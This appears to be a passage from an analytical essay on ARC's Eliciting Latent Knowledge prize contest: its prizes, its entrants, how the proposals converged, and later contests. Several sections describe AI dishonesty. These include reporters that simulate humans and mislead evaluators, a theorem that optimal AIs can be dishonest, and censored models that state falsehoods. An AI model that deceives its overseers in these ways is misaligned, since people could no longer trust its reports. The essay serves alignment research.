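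His most basic worry was that nobody knew what the planned algorithms would look like. He reported that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, and his own estimate was much lower. ARC had supported him in writing the critique, and the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended it to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

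An ARC researcher conceded in the discussion that no realistic application could avoid the question of brute facts. In 2026 another, who had recently returned to ARC, took the bolder position that everything the network computes should have an explanation, and only facts about the outside data can be taken as given. On this view, researchers should be able to work out from a chess network how much losing its queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. This gives Matolcsi a way, at least in principle, to separate brute facts from those that need explaining, but it does not deal with the false alarms. The reply also accepted that an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds, so part of Soares's worry remains.

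ARC has since produced precise results on a narrower question. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher speaking for himself describes an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its internal numbers, with less computation than trying out random inputs. The algorithm's accuracy is an average over networks whose internal numbers are random, but trained networks have structure that random ones lack. He writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying and using such structure. ARC has mostly set aside anomaly detection, and nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined conjecture. After four years, ARC's stories had led to definitions for estimating what networks do, but not for telling whether an AI produces a good result for the right reason.

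Worst-case thinking still guides ARC's plans, sometimes usefully. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals no more than running it. If someone could scramble a trained network in the same way, analysing it afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms.

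### ELK in 2026

Worst-case ELK remains unsolved. As of November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's list of posts contains no announcement of a solution. The Center held a contest that year for better ways to estimate the outputs of random networks.

A theorem from June 2026 supports ARC's distrust of good test results. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) count an answer as honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They suppose that an evaluator is always right during training but will make mistakes in some other situation. A training method with no preference among AIs that perform perfectly in training may then produce the equivalent of a human simulator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions will be dishonest.

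The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It may not apply to methods that examine the AI's internals or favour some kinds of reporter over others, and most of the contest's proposals did one or the other. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI share the same concepts, so they set aside ontology mismatch. And the theorem shows what may happen but not how likely it is, so the reviewer who wanted probabilities can't use it to rank proposals.

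*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get truthful answers from Chinese language models trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often state falsehoods about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Three techniques increased truthful answers most reliably: having the model continue a plain text instead of replying in a chat, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it further to be honest about unrelated subjects. None removed all the falsehoods, so all of them would fail ARC's worst-case standard, but each is clearly better than nothing. The test is much easier than ELK, because people already know the facts and understand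 the concepts.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ARC's problem by testing methods meant for tasks that people cannot grade. These methods learn from easier examples or without labels. In one test, most of them sorted political statements by leaning, although the prompt asked which were true. In another, which mixed mathematics with political opinions, one method marked all the liberal opinions as correct. No method did well on all three challenges.

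The methods failed because they picked up on something more conspicuous than truth, and this happened without an enormous predictor with alien concepts. The experimenters could see the failures because they had the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that nobody will have those answers in the situations where such methods would be most useful, so a failure could go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

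## What the prizes did for newcomers and for research

### Where the money went

Of the 197 proposals, 32 (about 16 per cent) won prizes and another 24 received honourable mentions, so 28 per cent won something. The Alignment Research Center paid $5,000 to $20,000 for each prize, or about $7,800 on average, out of a total of $274,000.

Early entrants won more per proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the 30 proposals submitted before 14 January, from 25 people, as a first round. It awarded $70,000 to eight people, though it lists only seven. The average was roughly $2,300 per proposal, compared with $1,200 for later ones. Perhaps the best-prepared people entered first, or ARC's slightly uneven standards favoured them.

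Several winners already had experience in the field. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who won as a team, were AI safety researchers at DeepMind, and Abram Demski had won money in an earlier alignment contest. ARC did not say how many winners were new to the field, so it is hard to tell from the award figures how well the contest reached newcomers.

### A game for beginners

In the same appeal where he called the contest mostly a search for people to hire, Karnofsky argued that beginners should enter. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. He thought ELK suited beginners unusually well because the field was so young that there was little to read first, an entrant had to make only one move in a game with several worked examples, and ARC had invited naive questions. But he warned that most people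 would spend more than half their time working out the rules, and that many would lack the background to follow the report.

He also entered, though he had next to no formal technical education and had never written machine learning code. After 10 to 15 hours, he didn't think he was on course for a prize. After roughly as many hours again, he had proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had not sat on ARC's board. He wasn't excited about them as progress on alignment, but he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it, which had been his goal.

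Karnofsky was not a typical beginner, though. He had talked about AI with Christiano at length and had questioned the researchers about a draft of the report. When he asked why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem, they added an explanation, which they had expected readers to work out for themselves. ARC especially thanked him, and also thanked Carl Shulman, who went on to win a prize. Karnofsky's result suggests that technical training wasn't essential, but it is weak evidence about how people without such access to the researchers would do.

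Another person who received an award had been on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, for about a month. They had not expected to win and said the money made them want to try harder. (A month on one forum doesn't rule out long experience elsewhere.)

Akash, the participant who objected to rejecting a proposal over a single counterexample, gave the fullest account. ELK was one of his first encounters with AI safety, and he entered shortly after moving to Berkeley, California. He valued seeing how ARC proposed ideas and showed how they failed, and working out why his own strategies might produce a dishonest AI helped him understand the alignment problem better. In January and February 2022, people around him compared strategies over lunch and dinner and went on weekend retreats about ELK. Many junior researchers used ELK as their first test of whether theoretical work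 suited them.

Akash also invited a friend, Tamera, to work on ELK with him. She later moved to Berkeley, and by the time of his review she had a research residency at the AI company Anthropic. He thought the contest had probably brought her into the field much sooner, but he didn't know how many similar cases there were. He guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The lower figure is easy to believe, since 25 people had entered by mid-January.

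LessWrong's organisers paid Akash $200 for this review, according to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, which singled out its detail about how ELK had affected him and his cohort. But the review is one person's recollection, and Akash gave the prizes only part of the credit. Several other efforts to bring people into AI safety were growing at the same time, and newcomers had few other concrete problems to work on. Some of the conversations and retreats might have happened even if ARC had published the report without offering prize money.

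Jacob Hilton, who now does research with ARC, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. ARC does not appear to have credited the contest with recruiting him, and he might have joined anyway. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, by Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (December 2026), reports results from ARC's current programme.

### Confusion and silence

Akash said that one of the most common complaints about ARC's report was that it was long and dense. Another LessWrong reviewer praised the report as a model of how to present a concrete problem, but had stopped reading after the first few pages.

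Even people who persisted often could not tell what a solution would be for. Akash compared the report to a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. He heard people ask whether ELK was the whole of alignment, how anyone would get such a powerful predictor before it overpowered humanity, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent too. He thought that if ARC had been clearer about this, the argument Soares started seven months later would have begun sooner and involved more people.

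The vault example also misled some readers. One discussion group found the robber confusing because he seemed to be an outside adversary, while the real worry was that the AI would fool people. Another commenter proposed putting the diamond in a plexiglass box lined with sensors, which might protect a real diamond but doesn't address that worry.

The commenter who disliked the uncertain closing date had other commitments and wanted to spread the work over a couple of weeks, but feared that Karnofsky's appeal would bring in enough entries to end the contest early.

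throwaway8238, who had argued that the problem was unsolvable, had no experience in AI safety and entered partly to find out whether to change careers. ARC sent brief comments on one part of the entry, about what reading the report had been like, but none on the analysis, and did not answer a follow-up message. throwaway8238 then asked the forum whether the entry was "Not Even Wrong", meaning too confused to be worth refuting. One person replied that silence from busy judges was no signal of anything, and another went through the entry bluntly, pointing out where it made no sense to them. throwaway8238 found both replies helpful and decided that a lack of feedback was a weak signal at most.

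ARC had promised feedback only if it had time, and throwaway8238 said it owed entrants nothing. But a contest meant to show people whether they are suited to the work needs to give unsuccessful entrants some feedback, because the verdicts alone were a poor guide. ARC made fuzzy judgement calls, and said it had no doubt also made plenty of mistakes that it did not have time to correct. Since 72 per cent of proposals won nothing, some promising people may have wrongly concluded that they were unsuited to the work.

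### What 197 proposals added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was happy with how many people took part and surprised by the quality of the entries. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC. At a high level, however, most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its list of winners, which is sorted by idea, shows this overlap.

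| Main idea | Winning people or teams listed |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to a second AI | 16 |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | 6 |
| Train a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly | 1 |
| Use the reporter to make hypothetical changes to the predictor | 1 |

(Karnofsky is in the first two rows, although he could not accept a prize.)

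More than half of the listed winners had the same basic idea. Akash had some sympathy for the worry that ELK reduced independent thinking about alignment, and the table is at least consistent with that worry. The entrants had all read the same report and had to get past the same counterexamples, which probably steered them towards the same gaps. The contest didn't fail as a way of teaching ARC's method, since dozens of people worked their way to ideas that ARC's own researchers took seriously, but it was more disappointing as a way of finding new ideas.

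The amounts point the same way. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, and the largest award was $20,000.

Demski's entry, alone in the last row, is a good example of what the contest could produce. Suppose the reporter says the diamond is in the room. Training then asks what would follow if the answer were "no":

1. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer "no".
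2. Rerun the parts of the predictor's computation that depend on whatever changed.
3. Ask the reporter other questions about the altered situation, and have people judge whether its answers are plausible.

The direct translator uses the predictor's representation of what is causing the footage, so altering that representation should change its other answers in sensible ways. ARC replied by describing a reporter that checks one fixed spot in the predictor for signs of tampering. If there are none, the reporter simulates a person as usual. Otherwise, it treats the tampering as a coded instruction to assume a particular hypothetical, and gives the answers a person would expect. Altering that one spot can be a much smaller change than altering the predictor's whole representation of the room, so step 1 would choose the smaller change. The proposal and the reply are both ingenious, but neither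 brought a solution much closer.

LessWrong's readers thought highly of the original report. In the forum's review of posts from 2021, 238 people voted, and *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* lists the report fourth out of 149. One reviewer called it one of the year's most important posts for the growth of the AI safety community. Another thought it worked badly as an introduction and found Christiano's essay on his research method much more useful, though voters ranked that essay 27th. These opinions concern the report and the attention it received, and are weak evidence about the entries.

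The LessWrong moderator who promoted ARC's later post on anomaly detection was less enthusiastic about the results. The moderator guessed that people had spent hundreds of hours on the contest, but did not know of any new proposed solution that anyone had found very promising. The guess about hours seems low, since the total would be nearly 2,000 even if the average proposal took only ten hours.

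The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath went further. He thought most of the work on solving ELK was not particularly useful and often reinvented existing methods, such as sparse probing and interchange interventions. Sparse probing tests whether a small number of a network's activations is enough to read off a concept. An interchange intervention copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see what they control. McGrath was talking about work on ELK in general, but the comparison fits some of the contest entries, particularly Demski's and those that limited what the reporter could read. Reinvention is a normal part of learning a subject, so this criticism counts against the contest more as research than as training. McGrath did take the underlying problem seriously, but he would have attached it to something researchers could make progress on, such as extracting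 new scientific knowledge from AlphaFold.

### Earlier and later prizes

Christiano had already funded a similar contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which began in late 2017 and accepted articles on alignment in general. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported over 40 entries in the first round, many more than they had hoped for, and raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. But the four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that they were ending the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling.

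The earlier prize made 17 awards for 99 entries, which gave entrants about the same chance of a prize as ELK did. ELK attracted twice as many entries in a few weeks as the earlier prize had in a year, but it also offered far more money. ARC never repeated it, so nobody knows whether interest would have lasted.

In the comments on *Announcement*, one entrant suggested that about 30 people had tried early on but became discouraged because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce. Another commenter noted that the winners all seemed to work on alignment full time or to have financial support that gave them the time. A third-round winner disagreed and said he had developed his idea in his spare time while studying and researching molecule design. One person concluded from the discussion that beginners need gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring,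 rather than a single high-stakes competition.

ELK went some way towards this, with many medium-sized prizes and $1,000 for good attempts that failed. It was still a competition, and people had to do the work before they knew whether ARC would pay for it. Another commenter on the earlier prize thought that AI safety camps, where beginners work on projects together, were a significantly better use of money. Nobody seems to have tested this for ELK, either by following its entrants afterwards or by comparing them with people who received grants. At $50,000 a year (a salary chosen for illustration), $274,000 would have supported five beginners for a year, but it is unknown whether that would have produced more researchers than the contest did.

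A funder can also pay for finished research. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, describes $75,000 in awards to about two dozen researchers, mostly for work on AI systems that accept correction. He deliberately passed over well-known figures, including Christiano, in favour of less established researchers. Paying for finished work avoids betting on future ideas, but it doesn't help newcomers who need a first problem to work on.

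ARC's next contest, *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023), set much more precise problems. It offered $5,000 for each of two questions about filling gaps in a table of numbers so that the table is positive semidefinite, a property that every table of correlations must have. For example, if A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the missing correlation between A and C must be between 0.62 and 1. ARC asked whether a computer could quickly tell if the gaps can be validly filled, and whether it could quickly find a valid way to fill them in a special case where one is certain to exist. A proof that the task is too hard to do quickly would also win. ARC expected a correct answer to be about as easy to check as a paper at a leading computer science conference.

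Nobody fully solved either problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500 each and concluded that ARC was probably not overlooking a simple solution. ARC had wanted an algorithm for which halving the permitted error adds only a fixed amount of work. It now guessed that the best possible algorithm would multiply the work with each halving, and that even that would be challenging to find. In January 2024, Angell presented solutions of this weaker kind in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. Because the problems were precise, even the failure to solve them fully was informative. For $1,500, ARC learned that a property it had wanted from its estimation methods was probably too difficult to get, and it planned to ask for less. However, very few newcomers to AI safety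 could have attempted the problems.

ARC returned to large prizes with its 2026 contest on random networks, in which a computer measures the error of each entry's estimates. A footnote in ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". "More pedagogical" presumably refers to ELK, since ARC had considered ELK central. ARC still awards some of the money at its discretion. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, $30,000 goes to the methods that it thinks most improve its understanding. Entries also still converged, with the best ones in the warm-up round appearing to be variations on an algorithm ARC had already published. Many entrants seemed to have had help from language models, which the rules encouraged.

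AI systems may now do better than the people such contests attract when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to find training methods that reduce failures such as deception. AI agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these failures because public benchmarks can measure them, and they named eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is much harder to supervise.

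AI has also begun to take the breaker's role of finding counterexamples. If you estimate an average from n random samples, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that an estimator that uses a computation's internal workings could always keep this sum finite. Hilton and colleagues found several cases where this is possible, but an internal OpenAI model, in a collaboration with ARC, found a counterexample to the general claim.
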